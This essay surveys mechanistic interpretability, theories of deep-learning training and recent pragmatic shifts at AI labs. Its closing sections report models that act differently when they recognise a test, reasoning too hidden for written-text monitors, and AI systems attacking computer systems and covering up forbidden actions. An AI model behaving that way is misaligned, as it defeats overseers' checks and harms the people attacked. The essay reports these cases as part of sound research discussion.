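Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". The pessimist's best argument in the dispute about designers was that a part has no purpose unless somebody intended one. Researchers who seek only mechanisms can accept this and continue their work, since they want to know how the valves and muscles move the blood. But a mechanistic explanation leaves out what each part is for, which a programmer knows about a program.

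### Curve detectors, step by step

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is one of the best-known investigations of this kind. It studies InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog, and compares its approach to early cell biology, when microscopes first let people see what organisms were made of.

The researchers first observed that certain units in an early layer responded strongly to photographs containing curved edges, and that each unit responded most to curves facing a particular way. When they had a computer adjust an image to activate one of these units as much as possible, the result was a picture of curves.

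The units might instead have been responding to a limited set of curved objects that happen to be common in photographs. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) recounts that the team used artificial images to rule this out, and found that the units responded to curves of any colour, filled in or not, but little to straight lines and sharp corners. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph that excited one unit, its response faded and the unit for the next orientation responded instead.

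Olah and colleagues then proposed a mechanism. The layers before the curve detectors contain cruder ones, which respond to short pieces of curve. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects a crude detector to a full one, with one weight for each position in a small patch of the image. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights in this grid were arranged in a curve, surrounded by weights that were zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Crude detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they suppress the full detector.

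An example with made-up numbers shows why this arrangement works. The five weights along the curve are +1, the other twenty are −0.2, and a crude detector sends 1 wherever it finds a piece of curve. A complete curve in the right place gives a total of 5. If the same curve is moved to one side and misses all five positive weights, the total is −1. A busy texture that sets off the crude detector at all 25 positions gives 5 − 4 = 1, so the unit responds much less to the texture than to a correctly placed curve.

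If this account is right, we can use it to predict what an intervention will do. Suppose we change the middle weight on the curve from +1 to −1. A complete curve should now give 3, but a curve with a gap in the middle should still give 4, so the unit should respond more strongly to the broken curve. This is a useful test because few rival accounts would lead us to expect such an odd result. Olah and colleagues consider claims about circuits, which are groups of features and the weights connecting them, falsifiable because people who understand a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

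In a far more drastic intervention, they set all of the circuit's weights by hand, using only their account of how it works, and compared the result with the original. The two responded to images in much the same way. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning one that the account would probably have failed if it were false. The circuit runs through five layers and has about 50,000 weights, but its algorithm takes only a few sentences to describe. It combines edges into short lines, short lines into longer lines and rough curves, and those into curves.

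This comes close to Soares's test, which is to write by hand part of what a trained system does. But Soares wanted programs that nobody could write before, and programmers have long been able to write programs that find curves in images. The copy was also not exact, and Olah and colleagues admit that the circuit contains many small weights whose role they don't know. They also couldn't rule out that something other than curves occasionally activates the units.

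### How philosophers describe the method

Kästner and Crook argue that once an AI system is complex enough, people should investigate it as they would an organism. They describe three activities that biologists combine. Decomposition means dividing what a system does into simpler functions, localisation means finding the parts that perform them, and recomposition means putting the parts back together to see whether they do what the system does. Rabiza (2026) recommends the same three activities in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. In the study of curve detectors, the hand-set circuit was the recomposition.

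Their example of what this can achieve is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. People found that CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if they stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed this weakness, and a method that only highlights the important part of the image would point to the label without explaining why it mattered. Researchers then looked inside the network and found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

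One objection is that biology is a discouraging model, since neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of work. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are easier to study than brains, because researchers have complete access to their insides and can build them to be easier to take apart. Another objection is that a network's functions may be spread too widely to localise. Kästner and Crook answer that this is a matter of degree, and that researchers can find out how widely functions are spread only by trying to localise them.

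Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that researchers can learn from what philosophers have written about mechanisms in biology. They warn against treating the study of behaviour as an inferior alternative to looking inside the network. Biologists start with a phenomenon that needs explaining, and patterns of failure often suggest what kind of mechanism produces it. Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a pattern of activity in InceptionV1, and for the thing in the world that it represents, such as a curve in a photograph. Finding out *what* a network represents is a different task from finding out *how* it does so.

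They also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. A biologist may study an ecosystem, an organ or a molecule, and none of these is the only correct level. They think the best way to divide a network depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling its outputs or understanding how it generalises. This is hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's idea that a network already contains one explanation to be found. But the researcher's interests only decide which question to ask. A biologist who chooses to study the heart instead of its cells can still be wrong about the heart, so the pessimist can't conclude from the role of interests that researchers invent the parts.

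### Choosing between explanations

Researchers sometimes produce two explanations that both seem to fit, so they need grounds for choosing between them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect such grounds from the philosophy of science and call them virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Their Bayesian virtues include accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the observations) and precision (how much it rules out). Another virtue is accounting for many observations together. For example, Olah and colleagues noticed that the weights of the curve detectors rotate along with the orientation each one prefers, so a single description covers the whole family.

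From the historian of science Thomas Kuhn come consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which here means success with observations that nobody had when the explanation was made. The physicist David Deutsch contributes the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this precise by giving an explanation *E* the score

log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that the explanation gives to the data, and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers this score. Suppose a unit that is meant to detect curves also responds to a photograph of a brick wall, and someone saves the explanation by adding "and that wall". Measured in bits, the addition might make the data eight times as probable, a gain of 3, but take 20 bits to write down. The score falls by 17, so the addition is a bad one.

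The last virtue is appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods often neglect laws, simplicity and the power to unify. That is, researchers have been better at describing particular mechanisms than at finding principles that hold for networks in general.

### Simple programs and alien concepts

Flint argued that taking networks apart is unlikely to succeed because nearly all possible programs are tangled, but many researchers suspect that training favours simple ones. They hypothesise that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) is a kind of program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that accounts for the data.

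In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described the ideal version of such a search, a learner that considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry this out in full. Gradient descent works quite differently, but according to the hypothesis it tends to arrive at similar programs.

One piece of evidence comes from a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023, which was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It was trained on about 30 per cent of the possible sums. At first it memorised these and did no better than chance on the rest, but much later in training it rather suddenly began to get the others right too. By then it represented numbers as positions around a circle and added them by combining angles, as one adds hours on a clock. Both solutions fitted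 the training examples, but the second replaced thousands of separate answers with one method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention Nanda's account as one that might count as explanatorily faithful.

InceptionV1 provides looser support. It builds many complicated detectors from the same simple ones, as a program reuses its subroutines. These cases show that training can find tidy programs, but not that it usually does. The loss doesn't directly reward short programs, and nobody has fully explained why gradient descent should tend to find them. The addition network was also small, and its training included a penalty on large weights, which may have pushed it towards the tidier method. Researchers have few other examples as clean as the addition network.

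Even a simple program might use concepts that people can't grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and concede that the research programme would be under threat if networks relied on many of them. They therefore propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, within some limit of complexity yet to be defined. The weak form covers only most of what is important. In both forms, the conjecture is that a suitable explanation exists, however hard it may be to find, and that people can use notes, tools and plenty of time to understand it.

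The explanation also has to be reasonably short. A complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input is always available and proves what its output for that input is, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the conjecture is true, but invite others to make it precise and prove or refute it. The existing evidence comes from cases such as the "high-low frequency detectors" that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. These units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which seems to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers hadn't expected such a feature and were confused by it at first, but thought it simple once they understood it. Kästner and Crook add that scientists regularly invent concepts when they lack them. This is encouraging, but successes are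 easier to notice than failures, because a truly alien concept in InceptionV1 would look to researchers like a unit they hadn't managed to explain yet.

### Limits that the researchers accept

Olah and colleagues also found many units that were hard to interpret on their own. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them combines 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

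The team found a clue to the cause in another part of the network. One layer contained a unit that detected only cars, but the next layer spread this information over several units that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has units. Since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, later layers can usually distinguish between them. Researchers have since developed ways to separate the mixed features. Amodei reports that Anthropic used one of these methods to find more than 30 million features in a commercial language model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion.

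The curve detectors also make up only a small part of one network. Olah and colleagues said they had barely begun to understand even that network, and that circuits can be tested rigorously partly because claims about them are much narrower than claims about behaviour as a whole. They hoped people could eventually build up the larger claims from the smaller ones. They also hoped similar circuits would turn up in different networks. Otherwise, researchers would have to start again with each new network. They had seen curve detectors in several networks, but called their evidence anecdotal.

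Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations depend partly on the people who want them. Someone who wants to steer a network roughly can ignore details that matter to someone who must guarantee its safety. Research methods also rest on assumptions about what researchers will find, such as that only a few features are active at once. Mechanistic explanations cover only the individual network, so they may not explain a system in which several networks work together, just as studying one bird may not explain how a flock moves.

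Kästner and Crook concede that the work takes a lot of time, money and skill, and that it can't predict everything a system will do once it is in use. Explaining individual circuits also may not reveal laws that apply to networks as a whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this problem to deriving the laws of heat from the physics of particles.

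## The case for a science of training

The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas without tracking its individual particles. Some researchers hope to find similar laws for neural networks. They expect to find regularities mostly in how networks learn, and less in what any one network has learned. If they are right, it matters less that nobody designed a network's internal workings, because people did design the training procedure and can study its effects.

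### A short recipe with a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know can say how these weights distinguish a cat from a dog. They conclude that, for now, people understand networks best through the learning rule, the objective and the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections). They recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains learn to work.

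Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a trained network's weights may have no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short way to judge a position in Go, though people have long tried to write one in instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable Go games at 10^1600, from 100 choices at each of 800 moves. Knowledge that rules out half of these games hardly helps, because about 10^1599.7 remain.

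This counting argument is weak. The number of possible games doesn't determine the length of the best description, since tic-tac-toe has a quarter of a million variations but three rules. A rule of strategy also applies at every move, so one that halved the choices each time would cut 10^1600 games to about 10^1359.

Lillicrap and Kording argue more convincingly that a system with as much knowledge as people have must store a great many facts separately. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Nobody could work these facts out from a principle. The evidence available in 2019 was consistent with this argument. Researchers had tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

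A complete working copy of such a network may therefore have to be long. But someone can understand how a dictionary is organised without knowing every word in it. Similarly, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 follow a short algorithm despite their many weights. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may one day find a compact language for describing trained networks.

A science of training requires more than understanding the recipe. The code is short partly because it leaves out the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording admit nobody can take in as a whole. Even a student who understands every line of the code can't predict from it whether training will succeed or how well the finished network will perform.

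### A proposed mechanics of learning

In April 2026, fourteen researchers argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) that a theory able to answer such questions is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, after the mechanics of physics. In training, gradients move a network through the space of its possible weights, much as forces move an object through physical space. Physicists had to infer their equations of motion from observation, but people wrote the equations of training and can record every weight at every step. Training is still hard to analyse because billions of weights affect one another and the data have no simple description. Learning mechanics would therefore deal mostly with averages and totals, and it would make numerical predictions that an experiment could contradict.

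Simon and colleagues draw their evidence from five kinds of research: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which very large networks become simpler, empirical laws about summary quantities, theories of the settings engineers choose before training, and patterns that recur in very different networks.

The best-known solvable case is the deep linear network, whose units only multiply and add. The smallest example has two equal weights in a row, so it multiplies its input by their product, *u*. Suppose the right product is *s*. With very small training steps, *u* changes at the rate 2*u*(*s* − *u*). While *u* is tiny, it grows at a rate proportional to *s*, so a pattern twice as strong in the data emerges in roughly half the time. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger linear networks, given suitable data and starting weights, learn many such patterns independently,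 strongest first. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, though nobody has a general solution for their training.

Physicists derive the ideal gas law in the limit of infinitely many particles, and it describes real gases well. Theorists similarly study neural networks with infinitely many units in each layer, because they can then describe the units as a population instead of tracking each one. They found that these networks behave in one of two ways, depending on how the starting weights are scaled. In "lazy" networks the weights barely move, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In "rich" networks the hidden units change substantially and come to respond to patterns in the data. Lazy networks are much easier to analyse, but they never learn new features, and feature learning is much of what theorists want to explain.

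This work is based on the belief that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. Nobody has proved it or stated it precisely, but Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that engineers couldn't get any other way.

### How the loss falls as the data grow

Scaling laws are the empirical laws that matter most in practice. Within one family of architectures, the loss on new text falls smoothly as developers increase the data, the size of the network or the amount of computation. For data, the law has the form

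*L*(*D*) = *L*∞ + *c* × *D*^−α

where *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, *L*∞ is the loss that no amount of text would remove, and *c* and α are constants that researchers measure. Take α = 0.1 as an illustration. Ten times as much text multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, so it removes about a fifth. Halving the removable part takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much text. Developers use such laws to decide how to divide their computing budget before an expensive training run.

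Measuring a scaling law doesn't explain why α has the value it has. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive α from two properties of text. The first is how the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, which they find is roughly as *n*^−β. In a sample of *P* tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about 1/√*P*, so a network can't use tokens so far back that the real correlation is smaller than this. The distance over which it can use earlier tokens therefore grows as *P*^(1/(2β)).

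The second property is how much a longer context helps. As the number of known previous tokens, *n*, grows, uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor, and the gap above that floor shrinks as *n*^−γ. Given both properties, the removable loss should fall as *P*^(−γ/2β). Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. If β were 1, a value chosen here for simplicity, a hundred times as much text would let the network use ten times as much context. For TinyStories, the removable loss would then fall to 10^−0.325, or 47 per cent, of its previous value.

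Cagnetta and colleagues trained two kinds of language model from scratch on these texts, and the predicted exponents closely matched the measured ones. This is impressive because they didn't adjust the formula to fit the loss curves. But the prediction doesn't come from the text alone. Counting all long passages is infeasible, so they could estimate γ only from the losses of trained networks. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use everything within its reach, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. Simon and colleagues cite this work as progress, but judge that no theory can yet predict the exponents across realistic settings.

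Recent figures from OpenAI show how easily a trend can be mistaken for a law. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. This doesn't contradict scaling laws, which relate loss to resources and not to dates. But anyone who had treated the steady decline of the first three years as a law would have badly underestimated the decline in the fourth.

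### Why training becomes unstable

Gradient descent can overshoot. Picture the loss near its lowest point as a bowl, ½λ*x*², where *x* is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature, which is larger for a steeper bowl. The slope at *x* is λ*x*. With learning rate η, one step moves the weight from *x* to

*x* − ηλ*x* = (1 − ηλ)*x*

so every step multiplies the distance by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. The weight approaches the bottom only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be less than 2/η. A learning rate of 0.1 gives a threshold of 20.

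| Curvature | Factor | Distance from the bottom, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 |

The loss of a real network curves differently in different directions, and researchers call the largest of these curvatures the sharpness. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured it in 2021 while training three architectures to classify small photographs, using the whole training set for every step. In each case the sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then stayed there or slightly above. It levelled off at a different value for each learning rate, near the threshold for that rate. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

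If the loss were exactly quadratic, the weights would diverge once the sharpness passed 2/η. They don't in real networks because the curvature changes from place to place. A simple example is a valley with steeper walls at one end, where the weights bounce from side to side. If *x* is the distance from the valley floor and *y* is the position along the valley, the loss is ½λ(*y*)*x*², and its slope along the valley is ½λ′(*y*)*x*², where λ′(*y*) is the rate at which the curvature changes. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights towards the gentler end, and does so faster when the bounces are wider. Once the curvature falls below 2/η, the bounces shrink and the sharpness can rise again.

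Alex Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this mechanism in 2022. Later researchers used it to predict the path of the weights, and their predictions closely matched experiments. Researchers understand less well why the sharpness rises in the first place. Developers usually train large models on a random batch of examples at each step, often with methods that adjust the step size during training, and the theory doesn't yet fully cover those cases.

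### Settings that carry over from small networks to large

Engineers have to choose a learning rate before training begins. They can try dozens of values on a small network, but a large training run is too expensive to repeat, and the best value for a small network is usually wrong for a large one.

The reason is easiest to see in an output unit that adds up weighted signals from *n* hidden units, each sending 1. If the target is *t* and the output is *o*, one step of gradient descent changes each weight by η(*t* − *o*), so the output changes by *n*η(*t* − *o*). With 100 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.01, the output changes by exactly *t* − *o* and lands on the target. With 10,000 hidden units, it moves 100 times that distance. The curvature in this example is *n*, so the learning rate has to stay below the stability threshold of 2/*n*. Engineers can avoid the problem by writing the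 learning rate as η₀/*n*, tuning η₀ on the small network and keeping it for the large one.

In a full network, different groups of weights need to be scaled by different powers of the width. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out which powers would still let hidden units learn new features in an infinitely wide network. Other choices either make training unstable or freeze the features, as in lazy networks. Yang and colleagues then tested the resulting scheme, called μP, on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Under the usual scheme, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider, but under μP it stayed nearly the same.

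A similar rule applies to the batch, the set of examples used for each step. If engineers double both the batch size and the learning rate and take half as many steps, training often follows nearly the same path.

μP shows that theory can replace some trial and error, even for networks that nobody understands as a whole. Simon and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the explanation, however. The derivation concerns networks of infinite width, and doesn't fully account for how well the scheme works at the widths people use.

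### Whether different networks learn alike

There are signs that different networks learn similar things. If they didn't, a theory of learning could explain little about the results. Image generators with different architectures, for example, produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds increasingly match in which things they represent as close together and which as far apart.

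But larger networks can look more alike by chance. A wider network represents each input with more numbers, and when the set of inputs is limited, this raises scores on some similarity measures even for unrelated networks. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks involve more comparisons and a high score is more likely.

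Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They took 1,024 images with matching texts and compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. They shuffled the texts, so that each image was paired with the wrong text, and measured the similarity again to see how high it gets by chance. Suppose only one shuffle in twenty scores above 0.5. A raw score of 0.6 then becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and anything below 0.5 counts as 0.

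The result depended on how similarity was measured. One standard measure compares the overall arrangement of all the inputs. On this measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model are also among its ten nearest in the language model. Chance would give an overlap of about 1 per cent. On this measure, the correlation between similarity and ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

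A September reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), reports that agreement about relations between inputs survives the correction at larger scales too, and generally grows with the models' ability. The extent of the convergence is still in dispute, but both sides find that some of it is real. This is encouraging for researchers who hope to find the same circuits in different networks, but it doesn't establish that the circuits are the same, because two networks may group photographs in the same way using different steps.

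### Objections to the project

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to such a theory, the most obvious being that able people have looked for one for decades without success. They reply that the systems most worth measuring are recent, that physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the search, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. These are reasons not to be discouraged by earlier failures, but the predictions about scaling and stability are better evidence that the search can succeed.

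Sceptics also say that the systems theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that working up to language models will take a long time, but they argue that partial theories, such as μP, are useful before a complete one exists. Others think that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. Simon and colleagues reply that people should study networks at several levels, including a "psychology" of a model's abilities, personality and goals.

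Others think the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of training, since networks mostly reflect what they were trained on. Simon and colleagues want both. The work on scaling exponents supports them, because deriving the exponent required measurements of text and an assumption about how deep networks learn.

The last objection is that AI will solve the theory of deep learning before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to do so suddenly and on its own, and they expect human experts to stay involved. Even if that forecast is wrong, they argue, people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow, unless they trust the systems to police themselves.

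### What an average leaves out

A theory of averages can be correct and still not explain a particular answer. A language model's loss on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in each of two sentences, while another gives it 0.9 in the first sentence and 0.278 in the second. Both have an average loss of about 0.69. The second model will usually complete the first sentence correctly and the second one wrongly, but we can't tell that from the average, let alone explain why it happens.

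Loss also gives an incomplete picture of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, when models learn to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much open-weight models, which anyone can download, improve without a change in loss. Among those with the same loss, scores on a broad index of abilities rose over time about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov was unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

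The comparison with gases also has a limit, which Lillicrap and Kording pointed out for brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, so a few numbers such as temperature and pressure are enough to describe the gas. But each brain cell may be unique, with a history that goes back to the animal's birth. The parts of a trained network aren't interchangeable either, since replacing a curve detector with a copy of a dog detector could change many answers. Averages are useful for questions in which such differences don't matter, such as how much more text it takes to halve the removable loss.

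Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They want it to be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology. Biologists explain organs partly by how they evolved, and a theory of training might similarly explain why curve detectors form. It might also establish when interpretability researchers can justifiably assume that only a few features are active at once.

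Laws of training are therefore a reply to the pessimist's strong conclusion that only trial and error is left. But they don't explain why a particular model gave a particular answer, which is the kind of question most people have in mind when they say that nobody understands neural networks.

### Whether only the data are left to understand

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) deny that there is any such gap in our knowledge. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, they reject talk of black boxes as "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that people designed and built neural networks, and know their structure, their purpose and the function they are meant to approximate. They add that pendulums and databases also behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, yet experts understand them. In their view, companies encourage the sense of mystery because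 it helps to sell AI. They say that people don't understand the data a network stores in compressed form, and they compare a network to a database in this respect.

Critics of AI are not alone in seeing a network as compressed data. Pachocki describes training as producing a compressor, since a system that predicts text well can also store it compactly. But he calls this process less interpretable than ordinary software design.

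Guest and colleagues are right about how much people know, but in Marr's terms their list covers only the top and bottom levels, not the algorithm between them. The problem with their argument is that the same data can be compressed in many ways, each of which is an algorithm. The writer Ted Chiang gave an example in a 2023 essay comparing ChatGPT to a blurry image of the web. Someone shrinking a file of a million sums could look for repeated strings of digits, but would save far more space by working out the rules of arithmetic and writing a calculator program. The calculator would also give the right answers to sums that weren't in the file.

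Neural networks can differ in the same way. The small network that learned to add and take remainders changed its method during training while its data stayed the same. Someone who knew every training example would therefore still not know which method the network was using, or whether to trust its answer to a new sum.

Guest and colleagues also ask what more there is to understand about thousands of units once people understand one. One answer is what the units do together, which a person would still have to work out for the exclusive-or network even if they understood each of its two units perfectly.

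## The case that engineering does not need full explanation

Many engineers think a hospital that wants a network to read X-rays may not need to know what all the network's units do together. They may mean that a full explanation is unnecessary, because people can build good networks and make them reasonably safe without it. Or they may mean that a full explanation is unattainable. Neither claim implies the other. A driver doesn't need to know how a gearbox works, though any mechanic could explain it, and a doctor may badly need an explanation for a disease when nobody has one.

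### Alchemy and steam engines

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. He complained in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs, but not for systems that affect health care and public debate. One of his examples was a network that stopped learning after somebody changed how the software rounded numbers. He asked his colleagues for simple experiments and theorems.

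Yann LeCun, who had built up Facebook's AI research, replied online that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that the field was practising engineering, and that useful inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also warned that similar demands for theory had once led researchers to neglect neural networks for over a decade, despite good evidence that they worked.

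The steam engine is the standard example. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt's much better one went on sale in 1776. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published the first theory of what such engines can achieve, and thermodynamics took shape around 1850. So people built, sold and improved steam engines for over a century without a general theory of heat, which supports the claim that engineering does not need full explanation.

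Watt knew a good deal about how engines worked, though. He experimented with a model of Newcomen's engine and found that it wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after cold water had cooled it, so he had the steam condense in a separate vessel. He also knew what every valve was for. Engineers who train a neural network usually lack both that kind of knowledge and a general theory.

The example gives no support to the claim that full explanation is unattainable, because thermodynamics did follow. It also told engineers something they could hardly have established by trial. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

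1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, this is 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent. Rearranging the valves can't beat that figure, but hotter steam can. The alchemists who looked for gold were also ahead of the theory, and they had no way of knowing that chemistry cannot change one element into another.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

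Researchers in mechanistic interpretability used to be the least willing to do without full explanation, but two leading teams no longer make it their main aim.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the small addition network, and seven colleagues announced their team's change of approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now choose problems that could affect whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) turns out well. They measure progress with proxy tasks, objective tests on today's models that stand in for problems they expect with future ones.

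Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025. Anthropic found no misbehaviour in its usual tests, but only because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity as lists of numbers, one for a prompt about being tested and one for a prompt about talking to a real user, and calculated the difference between them. When they subtracted that difference from the model's activity during the tests, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda stressed how little understanding this took. The researchers needed only one pair of prompts and had nothing like a complete account of the model.

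Disappointment with sparse autoencoders also played a part. The team had spent much of 2024 on these second networks, which break a model's activity into many rarely active components. They judged them mostly by how accurately the components could reproduce the original activity. Perfect accuracy would have been wonderful, but nobody could say how useful a slightly smaller error was. The team learned more once they asked what they could do with the method.

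They list other obstacles to complete reverse engineering, including superposition, which sometimes extends across several layers. Modern systems choose words partly at random, hold long conversations and use outside tools, so a full account would have to follow many runs of the network. Networks also self-repair, which means that when a researcher disables one part, others may compensate. The output then hardly changes, even though the network had been using that part. Silencing a unit was informative in the exclusive-or network, but it can therefore mislead people who study larger networks.

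Google DeepMind's researchers can't rule out that more time and investment would achieve full explanation, and they describe it as one bet among several. They claim more firmly that useful work doesn't require it and that an additional researcher will probably do more good elsewhere. Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda is more pessimistic. He writes that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead" and that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

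The team still does some curiosity-driven research, within limits. Researchers start where they are likely to find something interesting, such as the records of Gemini 3's reinforcement learning. They explore for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether they have found anything. The task may be a test of understanding. For example, if a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should stop the refusals.

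In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that nobody could have planned the most important discoveries this way, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, let alone within ten years. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that looking inside a model takes extra effort. The results have to compete with methods that never look inside, so the work that survives is whatever performs best, whether or not it explains anything.

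The Sonnet 4.5 example lends this complaint some support, because subtracting one list of numbers solved the immediate problem without revealing how the model recognises a test. But the critics are arguing about how researchers should spend their time. Even if they are right that too few people will look for deep explanations, engineers may still be able to do useful work without those explanations.

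### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, by breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

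The reasons for proceeding without a full explanation are mostly about urgency. Developers monitor language models largely by reading what the models write, including the reasoning they write before answering. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity could catch some of what reading the text would miss.

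AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents want to know what happened inside the model when it acted. Anthropic wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, because training meant to make models behave well, called alignment training, often generalises poorly to new situations.

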